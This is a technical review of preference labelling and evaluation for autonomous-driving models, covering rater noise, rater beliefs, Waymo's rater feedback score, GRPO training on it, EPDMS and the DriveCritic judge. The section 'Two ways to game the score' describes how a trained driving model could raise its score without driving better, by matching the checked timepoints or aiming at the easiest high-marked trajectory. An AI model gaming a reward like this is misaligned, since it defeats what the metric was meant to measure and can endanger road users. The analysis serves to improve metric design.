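Raters may split 60–40 between two clips of a car passing a cyclist for at least three reasons. Some may have clicked the wrong clip. Raters may differ in how much risk to the cyclist they would accept to save a few seconds. Or they may agree on that trade-off but disagree about whether the car can steer accurately enough to pass closely.

Asking the same people again helps to separate random error from real disagreement. If 60% of annotators always choose to pass and 40% always choose to wait, everyone gives the same answer to two equivalent questions. If each annotator instead has a 60% chance of choosing to pass each time, their two answers match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer who keeps the totals but not each annotator's identity cannot run this check.

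Raters may still disagree when given better instructions. ElFadeel (2024), who has worked with annotators of simulated and real driving, recalls that they varied widely in what they considered safe, even with training and very strict guidelines.

### How much damage do random errors do?

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studied random errors using simulated raters. Each rater used a known reward to compare two clips of a robot, so the researchers knew the correct answer to every question. One type of rater gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. On two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, learning algorithms that did well with correct labels often did poorly with this rater's labels.

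*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports exact figures for PEBBLE, one of the algorithms Lee and colleagues had tested. The figures are scores for the walking tasks and success rates for the arm tasks.

| Simulated task | Correct labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Four-legged walking | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
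| Pressing a button | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammering | 37% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

With 10% of labels wrong, the four-legged robot's score fell by more than half, while the score for hammering hardly changed. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites Lee and colleagues for a loss of 20%, but no single figure fits such different tasks. The averages are also uncertain because each comes from five runs that varied widely. The table shows that a small error rate can be harmful, but not how harmful it would be for a car, since none of the tasks involved driving.

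Random errors could cause a loss this large because the simulated raters judged each pair only once, so nobody outvoted a wrong answer. With many votes per pair, the errors should cancel out. If A is the right answer and each rater errs 10% of the time, A still wins 90% of the votes, and the fitted gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, keeps A ahead. With 15 independent raters per pair, the majority would be wrong about once in 30,000 pairs. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and then memorise the errors in their data, as Cheng and colleagues note. Reinforcement learning can then steer the robot towards whatever behaviour the faulty reward overrates.

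Collecting more labels helped only on some tasks. When 30% of labels were wrong, doubling the number of labels raised the score on the two-legged task from 230 to 431, but raised the success rate on the button-pressing task only from 18% to 22%. This evidence suggests that a driving dataset with one answer per pair is at greater risk from random error than Motional's, which has 24 answers per pair.

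Repeated labelling corrects errors only if they are independent. If a rendering hides an impact, most annotators will miss it, and adding more annotators makes the wrong label look more certain. Lee and colleagues also simulated a short-sighted rater, who gives each moment of a clip 90% of the weight of the next, so that the end counts most. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, this short-sightedness lowered the two-legged walker's score from 877 to 763 and left the four-legged walker's score unchanged. It could do more harm in driving, because a drive may contain a single near-miss in its first second, whereas one second of walking looks much like the next.

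Cheng and colleagues also tested human raters, asking five students with no background in robotics to judge clips of a simulated robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers conflicted with a reward function written by experts. Cheng and colleagues call this an error rate, but the students were given no guidance beyond the goal, so some may have had a different idea of a good backflip. The problem is worse for driving, because there is no authoritative expert reward function for deciding which raters are wrong about a close pass.

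Some of the noise comes from forcing raters to choose. When simulated raters could call two similar clips equal, the four-legged robot's score rose from 620 to 743, higher than when they had to pick one clip from every pair. Lee and colleagues had found a similar benefit on this task.

### Beliefs about what the car can do

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) examines how raters' answers depend on how skilled they believe the system in training to be. In its example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who trusts the car's steering prefers the cliff road. If that trust is misplaced, the car learns to take a road it cannot drive safely.

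Two people with identical values can prefer different routes because they estimate the risk differently. As an invented example, suppose the cliff road takes 10 minutes and the inland road 20, and both raters consider a fall as bad as 10,000 minutes of delay. One believes the car falls once in 10,000 trips, which adds the equivalent of one minute to the cliff road. That makes its total 11 minutes, so this rater prefers it. The other believes the car falls once in 500 trips, which adds 20 minutes and makes the total 30, so this rater prefers the inland road. An ordinary reward model would treat the two answers as a difference in values.

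Dandekar and colleagues build such beliefs into the Bradley–Terry formula. Their version uses each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than what the car would typically do in that position, instead of the reward visible in the clip. They calculate the advantage by assuming that the car will go on to drive as well as the rater believes it can.

To test whether beliefs affect real answers, the researchers recruited 259 people online and split them into three groups. One group first watched a simulated car obey the law, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, with one faster and one more cautious drive in each pair. In one pair, the car either overtook a slow vehicle or stayed behind it.

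People who had seen the crashes chose caution more often than people who had seen the competent car (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crashes would be the more cautious about 65% of the time, leaving ties aside. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

The result is based on 138 of the 259 participants and only on answers given with extreme confidence. The researchers excluded the other participants, mostly for failing attention checks. A video of crashes may also make people more cautious in general, or hint at the answer the researchers hope for. Still, a company that shows its raters a polished promotional film before they start work risks influencing their judgements.

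Dandekar and colleagues used a computer simulation to measure how a labeller's wrong belief about an agent's movements affects the trained agent's performance. The agent tried to reach a goal on a grid of 49 squares without falling off a cliff, and a simulated labeller compared its routes. When the agent moved flawlessly and the labeller knew it, the trained agent scored 7.92 on average. When the labeller wrongly assumed that 30% of the moves were random, the score fell to 1.71 because the agent became needlessly cautious. When half of the moves were random, the agent scored −7.36 if the labeller knew this and −8.45 if the labeller assumed flawless movement.

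In this test, underrating a good agent hurt the results more than overrating a bad one. But the penalty for a fall only equalled the reward for reaching the goal, whereas the harm from a car crash far outweighs the benefit of arriving. Correct beliefs also did not always lead to the best agent. When 10% of moves were random, a labeller who assumed there were no random moves produced a better agent (3.11) than one who knew the true rate (1.47).

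They also proved that, in a simplified case with error-free answers about single steps, a labeller who misjudges the value of one action by δ lowers the trained agent's expected total reward by at most δ / (1 − γ). Here γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ at 0.99, the loss can reach 100δ, because the agent may repeat the mistake at every step.

The ideal belief in this theory is about the best driver that training on these clips could produce, which may differ from both today's car and a perfect driver. Nobody knows in advance how good that driver will be. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about known limitations, such as an unusually wide turning circle, and showing them recent driving by the current model between rounds of training. The first suggestion depends on raters being able to work out the risks from technical facts, and the second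 depends on the latest model being a fair guide to the next.

### Weighting, grouping or keeping the answers

Many remedies try to find out which answers to trust. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate how reliable each annotator is, infer the probable right answer to each question, and give more weight to preference pairs with a strong consensus. In their tests on language models, this outperformed widely used methods.

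Reliability weighting assumes that each question has a right answer and that people who often miss it are careless. This is reasonable when the question is whether a car touched the kerb, but it can reduce the influence of a cautious minority. Under one standard rule, an annotator who matches the consensus with probability p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). Motional's median annotator, who matches it 84% of the time, would get a weight of 1.66. Suppose another annotator is just as careful but objects to every close pass of a cyclist, and so matches the consensus only 70% of the time. This person's weight would be 0.85, about half as much, even for scenes without a cyclist.

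Cheng and colleagues' own method checks individual labels rather than raters. It trains the reward model mainly on labels that fit the model's current predictions. If the model gives a label a probability below one in 1,000, the method treats the label as an error and reverses it. With 30% wrong labels and twice the usual number of comparisons, this raised the success rate at pressing a button from 22% to 80%. It failed on the walking and running tasks when 40% to 45% of the labels were wrong.

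The reversal rule would be dangerous in the earlier example of the parked van, where the fast manoeuvre wins 9,999 of 10,000 comparisons and loses the one in which a pedestrian is hit. The fitted reward model gives that label a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the rule would reverse it and record the crash as preferred. The method treats surprising labels as mistakes, but in driving a surprising label may be the only record of a rare danger.

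Xie and colleagues' method keeps a set of possible reward functions and discards those that conflict with the answers, without deciding which answers are wrong. In its basic form, a single wrong answer permanently eliminates the true reward function. The robust form assumes a maximum share of wrong answers in each batch and tolerates that many conflicts. If the limit is two in a batch of ten, a reward function is kept as long as it matches at least eight answers. The developer has to guess the limit. In the cyclist case, it would have to be at least 40% to keep the minority's reward function, and a limit that loose would eliminate few candidates.

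Jing and colleagues gave less weight to moments when annotators disagreed. This raised their model's accuracy at predicting pedestrians' intentions from 60.3% to 61.7%, and also training on the written explanations raised it to 63.1%. The weighting improved accuracy by only 0.1 points when crossing and not crossing counted equally. Discarding ambiguous pairs is a more drastic version of the same idea. Both methods treat disagreement as a problem for training, although a car should be careful when drivers cannot tell whether a pedestrian will step out.

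If the division is real, a developer can model the groups separately. ElFadeel describes preferences as a mixture, in which the overall probability of choosing A is an average over the groups:

P(A preferred to B) = Σₖ (share of group k) × σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))

Each group k has its own reward rₖ. If 60% of people have a gap of +3 in favour of passing the cyclist and 40% have a gap of −3, the formula predicts that passing will get 59% of the votes. A single Bradley–Terry model would fit a gap of 0.37, which describes neither group. Recovering the two groups requires several answers from each person, or other information about who belongs together. With only one answer per person, a crowd of undecided raters would explain the votes equally well.

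The approach also assumes that the developer knows which group to serve. This is easy for a chatbot, which can give short answers to people who like them. In the cyclist example, a passenger in the majority would get a car that passes closely, but the cyclist bears most of the risk and may be in the minority.

The developer can also keep all the annotators' answers. PSI contains every annotator's labels, so a model can learn, for example, that 60% expected a pedestrian to cross and 40% did not. Some of this information survives even if the developer discards the vote counts. Helou and colleagues trained their models only on which drive won the vote, yet the random forest's confidence correlated with the annotators' agreement (a correlation of 0.73). The split for a single scene is imprecise, though. With nine annotators, the fewest for any PSI video, a true 60% share has a standard error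 of 16 percentage points, so most of the nine could easily give the opposite answer. With 24 annotators, the standard error is 10 points.

A planner that receives the spread still needs a rule for using it. It could reject any manoeuvre to which more than 20% of raters object, but in the cyclist example this would rule out both options, because 40% object to passing and 60% to waiting. The developer has to decide that an objection to danger outweighs an objection to delay. Motional's experts made a decision of this kind before seeing any votes, when they put collisions at the top of the rulebook.

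## Waymo's trained raters and the score built on their judgements

Waymo built rules into the judging, whereas Motional kept its rules separate from its annotators' votes. For the WOD-E2E dataset, trained raters used a written scheme to mark trajectories out of ten. A formula then uses these marks to give any plan a driving model produces a rater feedback score (RFS), which measures how closely the plan matches trajectories that raters marked highly. Research teams compete on this score, and several have also trained their models on it.

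### The scene and the moment

WOD-E2E contains 4,021 scenes in 11 categories, including roadworks, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and animals or debris on the road. Raters marked three trajectories at one moment in each of the 479 validation scenes and 1,505 test scenes. Waymo published the validation marks, about 1,400, and keeps the test marks secret so it can rank models with them. The 2,037 training scenes have no marks.

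To find the moment, a rater watches the whole video and works out what the car should do. They then look for the earliest frame in which the cameras show the event, and note why they chose it. According to Xu and colleagues, the car should already have begun to respond in that frame, for example by braking. A model planning from this frame also receives the car's movements over the previous four seconds, so the start of the braking is a hint about what the car should do.

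The choice of frame also limits what raters can penalise. All three trajectories start at the car's speed in that frame, so if the car approached a child at the kerb too fast, none of them loses points for the approach.

### Three trajectories out of 64

An existing prediction model, such as Waymo's Wayformer, generates up to 64 five-second trajectories from the chosen frame. Software sorts them by driving decision, such as changing lanes or accelerating, and picks a varied sample, usually fewer than 12. The rater selects three of these. At least one must show good driving, and the other two should show different behaviour that may be worse.

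Raters therefore judge only what the prediction model proposed, so the best response cannot receive a mark if it is missing from the model's 64 trajectories. Raters look for contrast, so the three marks in a scene usually differ, but the share of low marks does not measure how often cars drive badly.

The rating tool plots each trajectory on a map alongside the camera images and the other road users. Raters can move through the 20-second scene and see how each trajectory fits with what the other road users did next. Those road users move as they did in the recording, so a driver whom the trajectory cuts off does not brake in response.

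Raters also know how the scene ended. In the parked-van example, they can see that nobody stepped out, information the car could not have had at the time. Waymo's safety criterion covers collisions, near-misses and "other unsafe conditions", and only the last could include a danger that did not materialise.

### The marking scheme

Every trajectory starts with 10 points, and raters deduct points for faults.

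| Criterion | What counts as a fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision, near-miss or other unsafe condition | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law, including the rules around emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking | Unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Needless lane changes, hesitation, or over-reaction to distant or irrelevant road users | 1 |

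The deductions are cumulative. A trajectory with a single safety fault scores 8, above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving. As written, the scheme deducts the same 2 points for a near-miss as for a collision.

Raters may deduct more at their discretion, but the paper mentions this only for trajectories with "multiple concurrent violations". The supplement that Xu and colleagues published with the 2026 conference version also refers to the severity of "combined faults". Neither document says that a rater may deduct more for a single fault, however serious.

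A car that hits a pedestrian has often also reacted late and broken a law. Together these faults lower the score to 4 and allow the rater to deduct more. Many of the lowest-ranked trajectories in the dataset scored below 6. One fault of each kind leaves 2 points, so a score below 2 requires either several faults of the same kind or a discretionary deduction.

The scheme is weakest when a trajectory is dangerous but otherwise faultless. A car that passes very close to a child while obeying every law still scores 8. A car that slows down for the parked van may also score 8, if the rater decides it braked too cautiously and over-reacted to a pedestrian who never appeared. A car that keeps its speed past the van may score 10 if nobody steps out.

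### Turning three marks into a score for any plan

A model's plan will hardly ever coincide with a rated trajectory, so Waymo needs a rule for how close is close enough. It compares positions at two times, three and five seconds into the plan. Around each rated trajectory it draws a rectangle, called the trust region. A plan inside the rectangle gets the rater's full mark, and a plan outside it loses points rapidly with distance:

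score = s × 0.1^max( max( Δlng / τlng, Δlat / τlat ) − 1, 0 )

- s is the rater's mark.
- Δlng is how far the plan is ahead of or behind the rated trajectory, and Δlat is how far it is to the side.
- τlng and τlat are the tolerances in those two directions.

If the rated trajectory starts at 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more, the tolerances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. They shrink steadily at lower starting speeds, and are half as large below 1.4 m/s. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, which sets out the rules of the 2025 challenge, explains that the lengthwise tolerance is large because cameras measure depth imprecisely.

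For a trajectory that starts at 8 m/s and has a mark of 10, the tolerances are 0.5 + 0.5 × (8 − 1.4) / (11 − 1.4), or 0.844, times their full size. The lengthwise tolerance at three seconds is therefore 3.375 metres. A plan 5 metres ahead of the trajectory at that point is off by 1.48 times the tolerance, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.48, or 3.3. If it keeps gaining distance at the same rate, it is 8.3 metres ahead at five seconds and scores 4.2. Xu and colleagues average the two scores to get 3.8, then raise any result below 4 to 4, so the plan's final score is 4.

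The tolerance is the same in front of the rated trajectory as behind it. Suppose the trajectory in this example stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian. A plan that stops 3 metres further on would hit the pedestrian but still score 10, because it lies within the 3.375-metre tolerance. Mean squared error has the same weakness in emergency braking.

A low mark on another trajectory can correct this error under only one of the two versions of the rule that Waymo has published. Suppose the raters gave 2 points to a second trajectory that also started at 8 m/s, hit the pedestrian, and stopped 5 metres beyond the first. The plan is then 3 metres from the good trajectory and 2 metres from the bad one, inside both trust regions. Xu and colleagues give the plan the highest score it earns from any rated trajectory, which is 10. Waymo's challenge rules give it the score from the closest trajectory, which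 is 2.

### Bad plans that all score 4

Xu and colleagues show three plans that received the minimum score of 4. One drove fast between two rated trajectories, one that stayed in lane and one that changed lanes. Another turned right where all the rated trajectories turned left, and the third went straight on where they all turned right. These plans could be harmless or fatal depending on the traffic, but they get the same score as each other and as the plan in the earlier calculation that was only 5 metres ahead at three seconds.

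In the paper's version, a plan that exactly copies a trajectory marked 0 gets the minimum of 4 points. The challenge rules apply that minimum only to plans outside every trust region, so the same plan would score 0.

A good plan can also score 4 if it resembles none of the three rated trajectories. In one scene with an approaching cyclist, a model lost points because it drove much more slowly than the trajectories marked 10. No rater had judged that slower plan, and the formula deducted the points only for its distance from the rated trajectories.

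The minimum score also affects averages. For example, one model might score 8 in each of ten scenes, while a second scores 8.5 in nine scenes and drives into oncoming traffic in the tenth, for which it gets the minimum of 4. The second model has the higher average, 8.05 compared with 8.00. If the dangerous plan counted as 0, the second model's average would be 7.65, lower than the first's.

### Does a higher score mean better driving?

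Xu and colleagues first tested RFS by changing a simple driving model, based on Google's Gemini, in ways that should help in rare situations. The original model scored 7.14. Training on WOD-E2E raised the score to 7.22, using several cameras raised it to 7.30, and sampling several plans at test time raised it to 7.39.

The steps all go in the expected direction, but they are small. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*, trained two copies of one driving model that differed only in their random seed. The copies scored 7.998 and 7.945, a gap of about 0.05, which is not much smaller than the steps of 0.08 or 0.09 in Waymo's test. Waymo also did not ask people in this test whether they preferred the higher-scoring plans.

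The 2026 supplement adds a stronger test, in which Xu and colleagues made the car follow rated trajectories in a simulator called Waymax while the other road users reacted to it. They ranked the outcomes by measures such as collisions, leaving the road and progress. The best trajectory by RFS was also the best by these measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for average displacement error (ADE).

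This result supports the raters' ranking of trajectories more than the formula, because the simulated car followed trajectories that people had marked. It provides little evidence about a plan that ends up 3 metres away from a marked trajectory. Some of the 18% of disagreements may also be the simulator's mistakes. Xu and colleagues argue that fixed rules wrongly penalise a car for leaving the road to avoid a collision, but leaving the road is one of the measures in their own test.

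RFS and ADE were only loosely linked in Waymo's original 19 submissions, and the evidence from more recent models is mixed. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists both scores for ten models on the hidden test set. The correlation between RFS and five-second ADE is only −0.42, where −1 would mean perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement comes from one model, FROST-Drive, which had by far the largest error, at 3.57 metres, but a higher RFS than three of the other models. Without FROST-Drive, the correlation is −0.89.

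ADE may also agree with RFS more closely on the leaderboard than elsewhere, because both scores there depend on the raters. For the leaderboard, Waymo measures ADE against the trajectory the raters scored highest instead of the one the car drove.

The same ten models all scored lower on cyclists than on the other three scene types listed (roadworks, intersections and pedestrians). The best cyclist score was 7.89, compared with 8.95 for roadworks. The models may drive worse around cyclists, or raters may have given lower marks in those scenes, which would lower the highest score any plan could reach.

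### Poutine: training on the raters' marks

A developer can also use RFS as a reward. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) did this with a small vision-language model. The model first learned to predict trajectories from 83 hours of ordinary Japanese driving and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. It also learned from captions, written by a larger AI model, explaining why the driver had acted as recorded.

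Rowe and colleagues then applied group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to the 479 validation scenes. Poutine generated eight trajectories for each scene and received rewards based on their RFS and on correct formatting. This stage took 12 hours on four processors and raised the score on the hidden test set from 7.91 to 7.99, enough for first place in Waymo's 2025 challenge. The version without GRPO came second.

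The minimum score of 4 weakens this kind of training. If all eight trajectories in a scene score 4, GRPO gets no training signal from them, even if one stops slightly late and another hits a pedestrian.

Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's success partly to its choice of reward. A rival model, AutoVLA, used ADE as its reward and gained less. A later experiment casts doubt on this explanation. When Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) retrained AutoVLA with an RFS reward in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, its score on new scenes rose by only 0.04.

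Lu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, blame a lack of variety in the trajectories that models propose. A model trained on one demonstration per scene tends to produce near-copies of it, whose scores are too similar for GRPO to use. They generated 128 trajectories per scene with each of four such models and used the raters' marks to pick the best one. The average score of the chosen trajectories was still below 8.13, the score of the driving in Waymo's own recordings.

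To address this, they made the model attempt eight manoeuvres in every scene, including turning, changing lanes and slowing down. The best of 128 trajectories then averaged 9.14. In GRPO training they used two trajectories for each manoeuvre, which raised the score on 100 new scenes from 7.70 to 8.21.

The score rose from 7.37 to 8.63 across all 438 scenes in the experiment, most of which the model had trained on. This is more than twice the gain on new scenes, so a large part of the improvement was specific to the scenes whose marks were used in training.

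### Two ways to game the score

Lu and colleagues also changed the reward, because they saw two ways for a model to raise its RFS without driving better. RFS checks a plan only at three and five seconds, so a plan could hit a cyclist after one second and still score 10 if it was in the right place at those two times. They therefore check the plan every second.

The second weakness is the rule that the highest of the three scores counts. A model can learn to aim for whichever highly marked trajectory is easiest to match. Lu and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted sum over the rated trajectories:

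reward = Σₚ wₚ × yₚ × dₚ, where wₚ = exp(τyₚ) / Σ exp(τy)

Here yₚ is the mark for trajectory p, and dₚ falls from 1 towards 0 as the plan moves away from that trajectory. The weight wₚ depends only on the marks, so the model cannot change it by moving its plan closer to one trajectory. The setting τ determines how strongly the weights favour high marks.

This change makes it harder to reward more than one good answer. Suppose raters gave 10 points for passing a stopped bus, 9 for waiting behind it and 4 for a third option. Under the usual rule, passing earns 10 and waiting earns 9. If τ is 1, a value chosen here for illustration, and the trajectories are far apart, passing earns 7.3 and waiting only 2.4. A model trained on this reward would learn to avoid an option that the raters considered almost as good.

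### The 2026 leaderboard

Waymo is not running a formal challenge in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the highest score among the models below.

| Model | RFS on the hidden test set |
|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, as adapted by Seo and Joa | 8.135 |
| GGDriver | 8.110 |
| DriveMA | 8.079 |
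| NTR, two copies combined | 8.046 |
| RAP | 8.043 |
| Poutine | 7.986 |

Alpamayo writes out its reasoning before it plans a trajectory. Seo and Joa used RFS on 120 of the validation scenes to train a controller that decides how strongly this reasoning should influence the plan. GGDriver's designers describe it as a pure imitation model, but the part that chooses among its 64 candidate trajectories was trained to predict their RFS. For both models, training and testing therefore both use the raters' marks, but on different scenes.

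The top five scores lie within 0.1 of each other, and the scores of Li and colleagues' two copies of the same model differed by more than half that much. Waymo also lets a team submit six times every 30 days, so it can try several versions and publish the best.

The top score is close to the 8.13 that the recorded human trajectories received, but the two may not be comparable, because the 8.13 comes from the validation scenes, where models tend to score higher. Poutine scored 8.12 there before GRPO and 7.91 on the test set. Seo and Joa's system scored 8.30 on validation scenes kept out of its training, and 8.135 on the test set.

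According to Waymo's *End-to-End Driving*, the dataset mixes manual and autonomous driving without labelling which is which, although Lu and colleagues call the recordings human-driven. A model that scores above 8.13 on the validation scenes may therefore partly be outperforming Waymo's own software.

### Who the raters are, and what an 8 means

Xu and colleagues call the raters "trained human raters", and Waymo's dataset page calls them "expert labelers". Waymo has not published how many raters took part, what training they had, or whether they came from the cities where the cars drove. It has also not said how many people marked each trajectory or how often they agreed. Motional and the PSI researchers did report such figures for their online annotators.

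Without them, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether all the raters would have agreed on a given mark. Raters have to judge whether a car reacted in time, and their answer changes the mark by 2 points. Random differences in these judgements matter little over 1,505 test scenes, but they matter more when a model trains on a few hundred scenes with one set of marks each.

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, objected that RFS is expensive to extend to new scenes because people have to mark each one. They also found it hard to interpret because Waymo had not published a marking scheme, so nobody could say how a 7 differed from an 8. Xu and colleagues have since published the scheme, which partly answers the second objection. A trajectory with one serious fault gets 8, and an additional minor fault lowers it to 7.

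A plan may still score 8 for several reasons. It may match a trajectory with a near-miss, or one that braked needlessly and hesitated. It may also have followed a trajectory marked 10 but exceeded the tolerance by about 10%, which is 33 centimetres at three seconds in the earlier example. A developer has to look at the scene to find out whether the car needs to leave more room, brake less or change nothing.

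## One expert's labels for NVIDIA's driving judge, and their later cleaning

Song and colleagues, most of whom worked at NVIDIA, thought Waymo's human ratings were too expensive to extend to new scenes. They trained a vision-language model, DriveCritic, to judge trajectories in place of people. They still needed human preferences to train and test it, and collected them for scenes where skilled human drivers received low scores on EPDMS, a widely used rule-based driving metric.

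### Safety checks multiplied, quality checks averaged

EPDMS stands for Extended Predictive Driver Model Score. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) made it the official score of NAVSIM v2, a public benchmark for end-to-end models. Each model plans four seconds of driving from camera images. Software then moves the car along the planned trajectory on a map of the scene and runs nine checks.

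| Check | Possible values | Role in the score |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0, ½, 1 | Multiplied |
| Staying on the drivable area (DAC) | 0, 1 | Multiplied |
| Driving in the lane's direction (DDC) | 0, ½, 1 | Multiplied |
| Obeying traffic lights (TLC) | 0, 1 | Multiplied |
| Progress along the route (EP) | 0 to 1 | Weight 5 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0, 1 | Weight 5 |
| Lane keeping (LK) | 0, 1 | Weight 2 |
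| Smooth continuation of the car's earlier motion (HC) | 0, 1 | Weight 2 |
| Consistency between successive plans (EC) | 0, 1 | Weight 2 |

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

A zero on any of the four multiplied checks makes the whole score zero, so good progress cannot make up for a collision. Waymo's marking scheme has no such rule.

Cao and colleagues also showed that EPDMS predicts how planners do in closed-loop simulation. Across 83 planners, EPDMS had a correlation of 0.89 with a simulator's score, while ADE had almost none. But they left out lane keeping, traffic lights and consistency between plans, because the simulator does not score them. The test therefore provides no evidence on whether the lane-keeping rule is good.

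### Why sensible driving loses points

A car fails the lane-keeping check if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds. Its progress score is the distance it covers divided by the distance a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, would cover in the same scene. A driver who slows for a pedestrian who looks about to cross may therefore lose progress points.

Suppose a stopped truck blocks part of the lane. One car moves 70 centimetres to the side for three seconds and drives past. It fails only the lane-keeping check, so it scores 14/16, or 0.875. Another car stays in the centre of the lane, slows behind the truck and covers 70% of the reference distance. It scores higher, at 14.5/16, or 0.906. Failing the lane-keeping check lowers the score as much as losing 40 percentage points of progress. If the first car has to enter the oncoming lane, the direction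 check can also halve its score or reduce it to zero.

Song and colleagues calculated EPDMS for the trained operators whose driving is recorded in NAVSIM. On the test scenes, the operators averaged 0.90, with almost perfect scores for avoiding collisions but only 0.87 for both lane keeping and progress. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same overall result, 90.3 out of 100.

Cao and colleagues had already added a partial remedy they call a human filter. If the recorded driver scores zero on a check, the filter sets that check to 1 for every plan in the scene. In the truck example, the passing car's score rises to 1.00 and beats the waiting car's if the recorded driver also moved to the side, but the passing car still loses if the recorded driver waited.

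The filter can also leave bad driving unpenalised. It applies to every check except consistency, and *DriveWLA* (2026) lists collisions among the checks the filter can set to 1. In Song and colleagues' figures, the human drivers failed the traffic-light check in about 3% of test scenes. Some of these failures are probably errors in the map or light data, but with the filter, a plan can run a red light in any of these scenes without losing points. Cao and colleagues warn that the filter may hide important failures, because human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

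Song and colleagues used EPDMS without the filter. According to Gitpedia's copy of the NAVSIM changelog, NAVSIM's developers fixed a bug in the filter on 29 September 2025, about two weeks before *DriveCritic* appeared. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates scores from before and after the fix. Leaving out the filter affects Song and colleagues' comparison, because a working filter would have decided many of their pairs in the human driver's favour.

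### One author, 1,166 test pairs

Each of the 5,730 pairs in Song and colleagues' dataset contains the path a human drove and an alternative from a fixed library of trajectories. The pairs come in two types:

- In a lane-or-progress pair, one path fails the lane-keeping check but makes better progress, while the other keeps to the lane and is slower. Either can be the human's.
- In a progress-only pair, both paths have perfect scores on everything except progress. The human's path is always the slower one, by at least 0.2 on the progress score.

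The paper's main author, who had more than five years of research experience in automated driving, labelled all 1,166 test pairs. The author wrote a guideline, refined it during the work, and then checked every label against it. The author also discarded pairs that seemed too ambiguous to judge.

The author preferred the human path in 608 of 663 lane-or-progress pairs (91.7%) and in 304 of 503 progress-only pairs (60.4%). The 60.4% is a share of scenes, unlike the 60–40 splits among Motional's online annotators. It may mean that caution was right in 60% of the scenes, or that the author found many of them hard to decide. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement with a second annotator, so their data cannot show which explanation is right.

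Song and colleagues labelled the 4,564 training pairs automatically. They assumed that the human path was better in the 2,626 lane-or-progress pairs, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label the 1,938 progress-only pairs, with instructions taken from the author's guideline. GPT-5 agreed with the author on 82% of the progress-only test pairs.

If the training scenes resemble the test scenes, the author would have disagreed with about 8% of the assumed labels (roughly 220 pairs) and 18% of GPT-5's (roughly 350 pairs), which together make up 12% of the training set. The assumed labels always favour the human driver, so their errors all go in one direction and collecting more such labels would not help.

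### How well the judge matched its author

DriveCritic is a version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters. For each pair of paths, it receives images from three cameras, a map showing both, the car's speed and acceleration, and the lane-keeping and progress scores. It then writes out its reasoning and picks a path.

Song and colleagues trained the judge in two stages. They first told GPT-5 the preferred path in 1,100 training pairs, had it write reasons for each choice, and trained the judge to imitate those reasons. They then used a variant of GRPO that rewarded the judge for picking the labelled path. Agreement with the author's labels on the test pairs rose from 48.0% before training to 64.5% after the first stage and 76.0% after the second.

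EPDMS agreed with the author on only 41.4% of the pairs, and GPT-5 without the guideline agreed on 55.2%. Song and colleagues' project page gives higher figures for both, 46.6% and 60.9%. The choice of pairs explains part of EPDMS's poor result. In a progress-only pair, EPDMS always scores the faster path higher, so it could match the author in only 199 of those 503 pairs.

A judge that always picked the human path would have matched the author in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%, slightly more than DriveCritic's 76.0%. ADE always picks the human path, because that path has an error of zero. DriveCritic isn't given which path is the human's, so it has a harder task and can judge scenes with no human recording. Still, its accuracy looks less impressive beside this baseline than beside EPDMS.

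DriveCritic's answers also depended on the order of the two paths. When Song and colleagues swapped them, it kept its choice in 81.8% of pairs. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. These figures imply that DriveCritic agreed with the author in both orders on only about 67% of pairs. It also sees a single moment instead of a video, which Song and colleagues say can cause mistakes when, for example, a traffic light is changing.

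### Which pairs the cleaning removed

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a second NVIDIA judge and tested it on the same pairs. Two of them, Xinglong Sun and Jose Alvarez, had also worked on DriveCritic. *DriveJudge* reports that GPT-4 annotated the test pairs and humans verified the answers, whereas Song and colleagues originally wrote that the main author annotated them. This matters because people checking a machine's answer may accept one they would not have given themselves.

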